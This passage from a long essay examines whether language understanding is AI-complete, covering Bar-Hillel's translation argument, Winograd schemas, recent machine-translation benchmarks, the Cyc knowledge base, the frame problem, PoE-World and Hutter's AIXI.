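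Many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues expected context to resolve ambiguous words. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, for whom the author wrote the text. His story about a toy box in a pen doesn't give the size of anything, but readers already know that a toy box is too big to go inside a writing pen and small enough to go inside a playpen. Looking for associated words doesn't solve the problem either. A program that chooses the French word *plume* (a writing pen) whenever "inkstand" is nearby will correctly translate "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate it in "The inkstand was in the pen".

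When Bar-Hillel presented this argument, colleagues usually asked why one couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. But the next sentence might depend on a different fact, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He added that the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He allowed that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed how to get it to make them when a person would.

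Bar-Hillel did not know how common such sentences are, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises human-quality translation needs a human to check the output. He also warned of what others had called the "80% fallacy". The last 20% of the work takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and he thought a few percent would never be achieved. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that even for scientific and technical texts, the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

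This reasoning underlies the usual case for calling language understanding AI-complete. Shapiro included it because it requires encyclopedic knowledge, and Yampolskiy lists as candidates both machine translation and word-sense disambiguation, the problem of choosing between the two senses of "pen". If a machine translator may need any fact that people know, and the ability to infer the rest, then building one means building much of a general intelligence.

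But the argument shows only that someone with the encyclopedia could translate the sentence, so translation is no harder than having the encyclopedia. Proving that translation is at least as hard would require a reduction in the other direction, showing how to get the encyclopedia's contents out of a perfect translator. This is possible for some facts. To learn whether toy boxes fit inside writing pens, one could give the translator Bar-Hillel's story and see which word it uses for "pen". But for most facts, there is no convenient ambiguity that would reveal them this way.

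The difficulty of translation also depends on the quality required. Human translators have no universal encyclopedia, so matching them can't require one. Bar-Hillel's argument supports at most the claim that human-quality translation is AI-complete. The "at least" in "at least AI-complete" would apply only to a translator that never makes a mistake about the world.

### Winograd schemas

Half a century later, the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned the same reasoning into a test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ only in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example, about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because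 they "feared" or "advocated" violence.

The best-known schema is Levesque's own:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the sentence with "large" and to the suitcase in the one with "small". Working this out requires knowing that a thing doesn't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small. Grammar can't settle the question, because both sentences have the same structure. The test uses one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, and asks what is too large (or too small). A rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. People score around 95%.

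Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by shallow means. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]" fails because pills can't be pregnant. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]" fails because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

Some Winograd schemas can be reduced to translation problems. In French, *trophée* (trophy) is masculine and *valise* (suitcase) is feminine, so a translator must write *il* when "it" refers to the trophy and *elle* when it refers to the suitcase. A perfect English-to-French translator would therefore solve every schema whose two nouns differ in gender in French, so perfect translation is at least as hard as solving those schemas.

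The designers had to guess at a different link, from schemas to common sense in general. They knew that a few hundred sentences cover only a small part of what people know. But as Kocijan and colleagues recall, they believed that a system able to reason with that part would know much more and be able to learn the rest.

### How the test fell

Some researchers doubted this guess from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who constructed most of the schemas, that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. He thought pronouns were one type of example among thousands. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources would solve the challenge.

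The only competition took place in 2016. It began with a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, taken mostly from published texts, before the schemas themselves. The best of six programs got 58% right. In 2018, systems based on the language model BERT did no better on a version of the schemas than always giving the most frequent answer. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, and colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. In June another team scored 89.0% on the version used in 2018, and by November a third team had reached 90.1% on the standard set. The 2019 systems were language models trained on large amounts of text, in some cases with extra training on similar pronoun problems.

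Kocijan and colleagues concede that the doubters were right. They write that a system can solve Winograd schemas without being able to reason from common sense, and that its success is even weaker evidence that it is intelligent. They cite a 2021 critique by Elazar and colleagues, which argues that the progress may be partly illusory because of lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and training data that leaked the relevant knowledge. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly.

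The leftover clues alone can't account for much of the result. An earlier analysis found that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. Word association picks the roof because people repair roofs more often than trees. A system that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%. To reach 90.1%, it would have to get about 89% of the other 236 right. Leakage is harder to rule out because the schemas had been on the web for years.

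"Leakage" of knowledge is an odd complaint, though, because the test was meant to show whether a machine has common knowledge, and people also acquire much of theirs by reading. Critics can fairly object instead to a model that learns the answer to one sentence without the general fact behind it. Kocijan and colleagues reported in 2022 that models which chose the right noun often could not give, or even recognize, the right explanation, but those models were much weaker than today's.

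### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

The main public comparison of translation systems is the yearly shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For the 2025 round, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues collected new texts and chose the harder ones where they had enough to choose from (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). For most language pairs, professional translators marked the errors in each machine or human translation and then scored it from 0 to 100.

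| Language pair | Best machine score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each language pair had its own annotators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues caution that professionals produced the human translations, but without the checks that a published or sworn translation would go through. The annotators' stylistic preferences may also have affected the scores.

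Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen" in his example. Translation systems that match professionals over whole documents must make such choices correctly nearly all the time. They learned what they needed by training on text, without a hand-written encyclopedia, and this approach is closer to Weaver's proposal than to Bar-Hillel's views. Whether the training gave them a coherent model of the world is a separate question.

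Machine translation in 2025 was weaker in some languages than in others. Algharb, the system that ranked first for translation into Chinese, scored 3.2 into Egyptian Arabic. The top system for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 11.5, though the four annotators hardly agreed with one another. Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. From English into Russian, the best system scored 77.0 on speech and 94.8 on fiction. The fiction scores may overstate the systems' ability, since the organizers did not select those texts for difficulty, and counting errors is a poor way to measure how well a translation captures an author's voice.

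By late 2026 the gap in translation quality between languages had narrowed a good deal. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its new translation models, also gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The OpenAI model scored 95.2 out of 100 for translation between English and 31 widely used languages, and 93.8 for 64 languages with less training data. It scored 89.5 on texts from the 2026 WMT round. Between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, it scored 92.1 by one method and 71.8 by another. Both methods use language models as judges, and the difference between their scores suggests that at least one is unreliable for these languages.

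In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) set out to avoid a more general weakness of such judges. They invited people to submit texts that a good human translator can handle but machines cannot. The platform accepted a text only if at least eight of ten systems failed on it, and each contributor specified what a correct translation must get right. The first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

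One example in the collection resembles Bar-Hillel's: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, because they hold a men's record, but the usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated them as women. In an Italian example, someone asks how to say *formaggio* in English. Most models translated *formaggio* along with the rest of the sentence, producing "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. The most common difficulties in the collection are metaphors, cultural references and words with several meanings.

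Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the 911-example test set, passing about 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about a third, and Google Translate under 4%. Stronger models have appeared since. The figures also don't measure performance on ordinary text, since the collection consists of sentences that most systems get wrong. Even in this collection, the errors are easy to miss. When bilingual annotators scored a sample without seeing the contributors' rules, the human translations averaged 81 and Gemini's 77. With the rules, the averages were 91 and 68. Of six language models that judged translations without the rules, five preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's translations to the correct human ones.

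Zouhar and colleagues then ran an experiment that bears directly on Bar-Hillel's eight chairs. When they showed the models the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models first had to write such rules themselves, it rose only to 13%. Some of the improvement is trivial, because a rule may simply state the right word. But in other cases, such as a rule that men hold men's records, the model very likely already has the fact and, without the rule, fails to use it when translating. In 1960 Bar-Hillel had seen no serious proposal for getting a machine to use the facts it has, which is a different problem from giving it an encyclopedia.

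### What follows when an AI-complete problem is solved

Anyone impressed by the WMT results has to reject one of three claims that can't all be true: that solving translation would amount to human-level general intelligence, that current machines have solved it, and that current machines lack human-level general intelligence.

One can say that the task was never AI-complete, which is what Kocijan and colleagues concluded about Winograd schemas and what Hofstadter had expected. Ordinary translation evidently doesn't take general intelligence. The strongest support for this is Tencent's largest Hy-MT3 model, a specialized system that uses only about three billion parameters at a time and that nobody would take for a general intelligence. It averaged 88.5 across Tencent's general translation tests, against 92.1 for GPT-6.1-Sol, and slightly outscored every general model that answered without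 a reasoning phase.

Another answer is that the machines are generally intelligent. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of the day already had the most important parts of general intelligence, despite their flaws. Skill at translation would establish that a model is generally intelligent only if translation were known to be AI-complete, and nobody has proved that it is. So the case has to rest on how many other tasks the same model can do, including ones its makers did not train it for, and on whether a person would make the same mistakes.

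The remaining option is that machines have solved only a restricted version of translation. Groppe and Jain say this of AI-complete problems in general. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar position on translation in its subtitle, "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". Bar-Hillel's warning about the last 20% leads to the same conclusion. On this view, the restricted version is translating typical documents, and the unrestricted version includes every sentence that a human translator could handle.

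The *Last Translation Benchmark* results favor this third answer, at least for models up to the summer of 2026. They also show that specialized systems do far worse than the best general models on the hard examples, a gap that the average scores hide. HY-MT2, the predecessor of Tencent's new models, passed about 4%, and Google's TranslateGemma about 7%. Selection can't explain the gap, because contributors saw the output of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and looked for sentences that would defeat them, but never saw the output of the two specialized systems. Size may explain part of it, since the specialized systems are much smaller. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if narrow methods can handle common cases but rare ones depend on general ability.

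This answer can be defended against any result. Whenever machines master one set of sentences, someone can collect a harder set and call the old one restricted, and a benchmark limited to sentences that most current systems fail will always look unsolved. Fixing the standard in advance would prevent this. The standard could be, for instance, a high pass rate on new sentences that independent human translators get right, chosen without looking at how machines translate them. A system that met it would have solved translation in the sense that matters here, and one could then test what else the system can do. If it could only translate, and could not plan a trip or find a bug in a program, translation was never AI-complete. If every system that met the standard could also do most of what people do, the label would have been a good prediction, although this correlation would still fall short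 of a reduction like the one Karp gave for subset sum.

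## Cyc and the attempt to write down common knowledge

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), a project to write down the knowledge that printed encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Bar-Hillel had dismissed the idea of giving a machine an encyclopedia of everything people know. Cyc is the most sustained attempt so far to state a usable theory of the everyday world in logic. According to Copeland's *CYC*, it began with a budget of $50 million and aimed to capture a significant percentage of the common-sense knowledge of a 20th-century Westerner.

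Lenat's target was lower than a correct theory of the world. Yuxi Liu, who published a long critical history of Cyc in 2025, notes that Lenat wanted to record what non-botanists believe about plants, including mistakes such as the belief that a banana is not a berry. People already have this knowledge, so writing it down should take nothing beyond human intelligence. If Lenat's problem was as hard as general intelligence, it was therefore AI-complete and no harder.

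Lenat expected people to write down only part of what Cyc would know. Two of his earlier programs, which searched for new mathematical concepts and new rules of thumb, had made promising discoveries and then stopped making them. He concluded that a machine can learn only things close to what it already knows, so it needs a great deal of knowledge to start with. His staff would enter this by hand, which he compared to priming a pump. The system would then learn by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run its own experiments.

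### Assertions, inference and contexts

Lenat's company, Cycorp, stores knowledge as *assertions*, statements in a logical language called CycL. To find what to state, its staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would then generalise this knowledge as far as they could while keeping it usually true: animals have heads, and anything with a head has only one.

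General rules save a lot of work. Cycorp would have needed about a hundred million assertions to state, pair by pair, that 10,000 common kinds of living thing are distinct (no mouse is a moose, and so on). Instead it used the biologists' classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

An *inference engine* is a program that derives new statements from the stored ones. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Lenat and Marcus answer this with six axioms, slightly reworded here:

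1. People love their children.
2. People become happy when they find out that someone they love has achieved something significant.
3. People smile when something makes them happy.
4. A person's first step is a significant achievement.
5. Whoever sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

In logic, the first axiom is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{Person}(x) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y)\big) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y),$$

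which means that any person $x$ who is a parent of $y$ loves $y$. The situation also becomes a formula. It contains a person $p$, a daughter $d$ and a walking event $e$, along with a clause stating that $d$ has never walked before.

By axiom 6, $d$ is $p$'s child, so by axiom 1, $p$ loves $d$. By axiom 5, $p$ knows that $d$ is walking, and by axiom 4 this is a significant achievement. So $p$ is happy (axiom 2) and smiles (axiom 3). The program does this in reverse, assuming that $p$ is not smiling and combining axioms until it reaches a contradiction. The chain of steps explains the answer.

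Read strictly, the list seems to be one axiom short. Under Axiom 5, the parent knows that the daughter is walking, but not that she has never walked before. A parent who wrongly believed she had been walking for weeks might not smile. Something this obvious is easy to leave out, even in an example written to show how the method works.

Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat at first thought the main problem was how to search for correct inferences. Search did turn out to be a serious problem. Cycorp separates what the system knows from how it reasons efficiently, much as McCarthy and Hayes separated the epistemological part of intelligence from the heuristic part. A general theorem prover can in principle work directly on the CycL assertions, but over a million queries in a row that reached the prover ran out of time, and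 Cycorp switched it off around 2013. The system instead uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way.

A theory can imply an answer that no available program can extract in time, which matters for the claim that a usable theory of the world would be enough for any intellectual task. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, Cycorp's staff would ask human experts how they avoided such cumbersome reasoning, then write another specialised reasoner. Making a theory usable is therefore a large and open-ended part of the work.

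Cyc groups assertions that share background assumptions into contexts called *microtheories*. Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* microtheory but not in the real-world one. Assertions about the year 2023 go into a 2023 microtheory, so the date doesn't have to be repeated in each one. When a new assertion contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the staff, who can often resolve the conflict by placing the two in different contexts. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, and functions that create more when needed.

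Cyc is therefore a collection of thousands of small theories that may contradict one another. Lenat thought a single consistent version was unnecessary and probably impossible. But useful conclusions often draw on several theories. If a statement holds in one theory and a rule that applies to it holds in another, the system needs further rules to determine which theories the conclusion holds in.

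### The frame problem

In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes came across a difficulty that affects any theory of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: after someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour, and after someone moves an object to a certain place, it is there. Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that it is now in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

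One can add *frame axioms*, which state, for example, that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. But with $M$ actions and $N$ properties, this takes almost $M \times N$ axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

A better solution is a general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, but these raised new problems. In the "Yale shooting problem" of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. A naive rule that minimizes change allows the gun to unload itself during the wait and the victim to survive, since this involves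 no more unexplained changes than the victim's death.

Logicians have since found workable solutions to the technical frame problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia considers more or less solved. There is still the wider problem of how a machine can tell what is relevant. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update the cup's location and that of any spoon in it, but it can't re-examine everything it knows after every movement. One could specify which facts matter in which context, as Cyc's microtheories partly do, but the machine must then recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because recognising a context requires picking out its relevant features, and what counts as relevant depends on a broader context. Copeland was disappointed by the answer that Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha gave to the frame problem.

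People also miss consequences, so a machine can match human performance without a perfect sense of relevance. But that doesn't help anyone write the rules, since they still have to determine where the machine should stop looking for consequences.

### The qualification problem

The rule that moving an object does not change its colour fails when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. A person writing the rule would probably not think of this exception, and no list of the conditions under which a rule holds is ever complete. This is called the *qualification problem*.

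Even rules that sound like definitions have exceptions. One such rule is that every person has a biological mother, who is a different and older person. Lenat and Marcus point out that if this were true without exception, there would already have been infinitely many people.

In Cyc, nearly all assertions are true only by default. For example, teachers are typically sedentary, but gym teachers are an exception. A particular gym teacher may be an exception to that, and the same teacher may be yet another exception while recovering from an injury. When several rules apply, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and generally gives precedence to the more specific ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so if Fred lives in Vitoria, the preferred conclusion is that he speaks Basque.

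Defaults let a system reason without a complete list of exceptions, but they make its conclusions uncertain. Lenat and Marcus call these conclusions strong arguments rather than theorems, and admit that a long chain of usually true steps can lead to an error. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step holds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, all hundred hold only about 37% of the time. A theory built this way may be a good source of advice, but it can't support a proof that an action is safe, which a formal specification would need it to do.

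### Size, cost and results

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms. By 2023 Cycorp had spent 2,000 person-years entering tens of millions of assertions. Liu puts the total at 30 million assertions and $200 million. The average cost of a new assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. This might mean that Cyc's existing knowledge was starting to make new knowledge easier to add, but Liu suspects that the later assertions were easier to formalise, since business rules that a client has already written down take less effort than common sense.

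Cyc never made the transition to learning by reading. Around 1990, Lenat expected the transition by 1995. In 2001, he predicted that Cyc would have as much knowledge as a typical person by 2007. In 2016, he declared the project essentially done, and Cycorp concentrated on commercial work.

Cyc was used for narrower purposes than its creators had intended. For the US government, Cycorp built a database of terrorist groups and attacks that analysts could question in restricted English. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a type of heart operation, and get a list of candidates for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes this system, which was also meant to explain why it selected each patient. Liu argues that such products are much the same as other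 companies' expert systems and database tools, and found no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage.

Outside tests of Cyc are rare. The most informative public one began in 2002, when Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their systems then answered unfamiliar questions like those in a first-year college exam. All three performed about as well as the median human. Cycorp's system lost marks for its explanations, which were usually correct but included so many trivial steps that the chemistry was hard to follow. One rival company, Ontoprise, had started without a general knowledge base. The test evidently didn't require common sense, but Vulcan had chosen chemistry partly because it was self-contained, so Cyc had little chance to benefit from its breadth.

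In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Davis says that the AI community regards Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, was sympathetic to the approach and asked Cycorp to demonstrate any task of its choosing at which Cyc clearly excelled. The year before, he and Gary Marcus had complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was a closed system.

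### The defence by Lenat and Marcus, and Liu's reply

By 2023 Marcus had joined Lenat in defending Cyc. Their paper, published shortly before Lenat's death, compares Cyc with the language models of the time. The models often produced plausible but false text and could not reliably explain their answers. Cyc gives a full chain of reasoning and the source of every fact in it. It also contains facts that people rarely write down because they are obvious, for example, that people believe cats can breathe.

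Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it handles language less well than the chatbots of 2023, and that it is often slower. They propose having a language model translate ordinary text into CycL, which Cyc would then check and repair. When they tried this with GPT-3 on a question about touching a blue object on a certain date, the translation looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date as the thing touching the object.

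Liu sees a near-contradiction in this proposal. Lenat had long argued that understanding language takes common sense, and that a neural network trained from scratch can't acquire any. If both were true, a language model could not translate English into CycL, as Lenat and Marcus wanted it to. The objection is not quite decisive, since a model without common sense could still save time by writing rough drafts for Cyc to correct. But it applies to Lenat's older position, and language models have since become very good at the language tasks he thought required hand-coded knowledge. The specific mistakes he and Marcus quote are also out of date.

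Liu also asks what was stopping Cyc from learning by reading if the knowledge was in place. This question is harder to answer, but Lenat and Marcus suggest that the obstacle was language understanding, which they call an AI-hard problem. Cycorp had hoped to reach general intelligence by first writing down enough common sense, but the next step, learning by reading, itself required solving an AI-hard problem. We would expect this if finding a theory of the everyday world takes general intelligence. It is weak evidence, though, because the project may have failed for more ordinary reasons, such as secrecy or a poor choice of representation.

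Cyc's reputation has faded, but more than 30 researchers write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource persists.

### Language models that write theories as programs

Language models can also write a theory as ordinary computer code, which a program can test against observations. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this for two Atari games, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key, is notoriously difficult for systems that learn by trial and error.

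Their method starts with a recording of less than a minute of play. A language model reads short stretches of it and writes hundreds of small Python programs, each covering one regularity. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of $-2$. If $h_t$ is the history so far and $o_{t+1}$ the next observation, the system combines the predictions $p_i$ of these "experts" as

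$$p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)^{\theta_i}.$$

The weight $\theta_i$ determines how much expert $i$ counts. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable, discards experts with very low weights, and repeats the process as it plays and collects more data.

For example, suppose the player presses "left" while standing against a wall, and the possible speeds are $-2$, $0$ and $2$. The "left" expert gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with weight 1. A "wall" expert gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with weight 2. The products are $0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.008$, $0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 0.064$ and $0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.001$. Dividing by their sum gives about 11%, 88% and 1%, so the player probably stays put. The "left" rule needs no exception for walls, because another expert can override it. This is a numerical counterpart of Cyc's defaults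 and eases the qualification problem in the same way.

The frame problem also returns, because some expert has to predict that things stay as they are. An expert that does not cover a property gives all its possible values the same probability, so it has no effect on the result. If no expert covers what happens to an object that nothing touches, the model treats every possible speed as equally likely.

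Piriyakulkij and colleagues used the finished model to plan moves and compared this approach with three others. In the first, a language model chooses the moves directly, without writing a theory. In the second, WorldCoder, a language model writes the theory as a single program. The third, PPO, is a standard method that learns by trial and error without a model. The researchers also ran tests on altered versions of both games, with more objects or a new layout, for which the system had no recording.

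| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21, so PoE-World still lost clearly. PPO eventually beat it at Pong, but needed over a million steps to do so, while PoE-World had at most 3,000 after the recording. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, only PoE-World reached the key, but its plans worked in only five of nine attempts at the original game and four of nine at the altered one.

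On random frames from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. It predicted single properties of moving objects correctly 76% of the time, compared with 58% for WorldCoder. A theory can therefore be wrong about most complete observations and still sometimes be good enough for planning.

These games are very far from open-ended reality. A separate program gives the system a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, instead of the picture on the screen. The researchers had to adjust that program by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. Cycorp's staff spent decades on the corresponding task for the everyday world, deciding what kinds of things there are. The games also have a small, fixed set of rules, and no character in them has beliefs or makes promises.

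Atari games also differ from the real world in that each is known to have a short, correct theory, since the original program fits on a cartridge of a few kilobytes. PoE-World's theory of *Montezuma's Revenge* is more than 4,000 lines of code and is still only approximate. An idealised learner that weighed every computable theory would have the original program among its candidates from the start, but PoE-World has only the fragments that a language model generates.

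## AIXI, a definition of ideal behaviour in an unknown world

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that gives some weight to every computable theory of its surroundings and acts on what those theories jointly predict. Its designer doesn't have to supply the correct theory, so AIXI seems to avoid the objection that a formal specification assumes the hardest part of the problem has already been solved. Hutter began with an easier case, in which the agent knows its true environment.

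### Acting in a known environment

At each step $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and the environment returns a *percept* $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Let $h$ be the history of all earlier steps and $m$ the last step that counts. In slightly simplified notation, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives the best action as

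$$a_k^* = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\mu(e_k\dots e_m\mid h,\,a_k\dots a_m).$$

The true environment, $\mu$, gives the probability of the percepts $e_k,\dots,e_m$ if the agent takes the actions $a_k,\dots,a_m$ after the history $h$. The brackets contain the total reward along one possible future. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible percepts, and each $\max$ picks the action with the highest average from there on. The two alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action. The $\arg\max$ gives the action that achieves the highest value, rather than the value itself.

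*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example with a playground slide. At step 1, the agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of 1/32 or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down at step 2 and receives 1/4. An agent following the formula rests when $m=1$ but climbs when $m=2$, since resting twice earns only 1/32 + 1/64.

No policy earns a higher average reward in $\mu$ than this one. A correct theory of the environment therefore determines the best behaviour, as step 1 of the argument requires. But finding that behaviour still takes calculation. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of futures by 100, so looking ten steps ahead means checking $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ futures. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,200 years, and looking one step further would take 100 times as long.

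Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers much larger problems, such as that of an agent that receives video images and responds with images of its own, with about $2^{65536}$ combinations of action and input at every step. Such an agent would practically never see the same input twice. The formula also treats every history as a new situation, so the agent can't look up what it worked out earlier.

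Some environments allow shortcuts. If the agent can see the complete state of its environment and there are only 1,000 states, it can work out the value of each state at the last step, use those values for the step before, and continue back to the present. With 10 actions, looking ten steps ahead takes 100,000 small calculations instead of $10^{20}$ branches. But an agent usually sees only part of the state. In that case, planning over an unlimited future is undecidable, which means no program can solve every such problem.

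Having a theory is different from being able to use it, as Cyc's slow inferences also show. The rules of chess are a complete and correct theory of what each move does to the board. With unlimited computing power, a program could go through every possible game and play perfectly, but no existing computer is nearly powerful enough.

This task is computable in principle, so the difficulty is the time it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that if the environment is known and computable, a program can choose actions whose value is within any chosen margin of the best. Finding the exact best action can be impossible, however, because when two actions are equally good, a program can calculate their values to more and more decimal places without ever determining whether they differ.

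### Weighing every computable environment

Hutter next drops the assumption that the agent knows $\mu$. To do this, he uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the preference for short programs with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k=1$ to 4, and then 58. Both rules fit the observations, but people prefer the simpler one. Solomonoff made this preference exact.

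Let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes an environment $\nu$ on a fixed reference machine, a computer that can run any program. This length is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $\nu$. The prior weight of $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit halves it. Adding up the predictions of all environments with these weights gives the mixture

$$\xi(e_1\dots e_t\mid a_1\dots a_t)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\dots e_t\mid a_1\dots a_t).$$

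Suppose an agent pulls the lever of a machine that sometimes pays out a coin, and considers only three hypotheses. The programs for "always pays", "pays at random half the time" and "pays except on every fourth pull" take 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, which the table converts to percentages. After each pull, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

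| Evidence so far | Always pays | Random | Skips every fourth pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| Three pulls, all paid | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| The fourth pull pays nothing | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Eight pulls, only the fourth and eighth unpaid | 0% | 2% | 98% |

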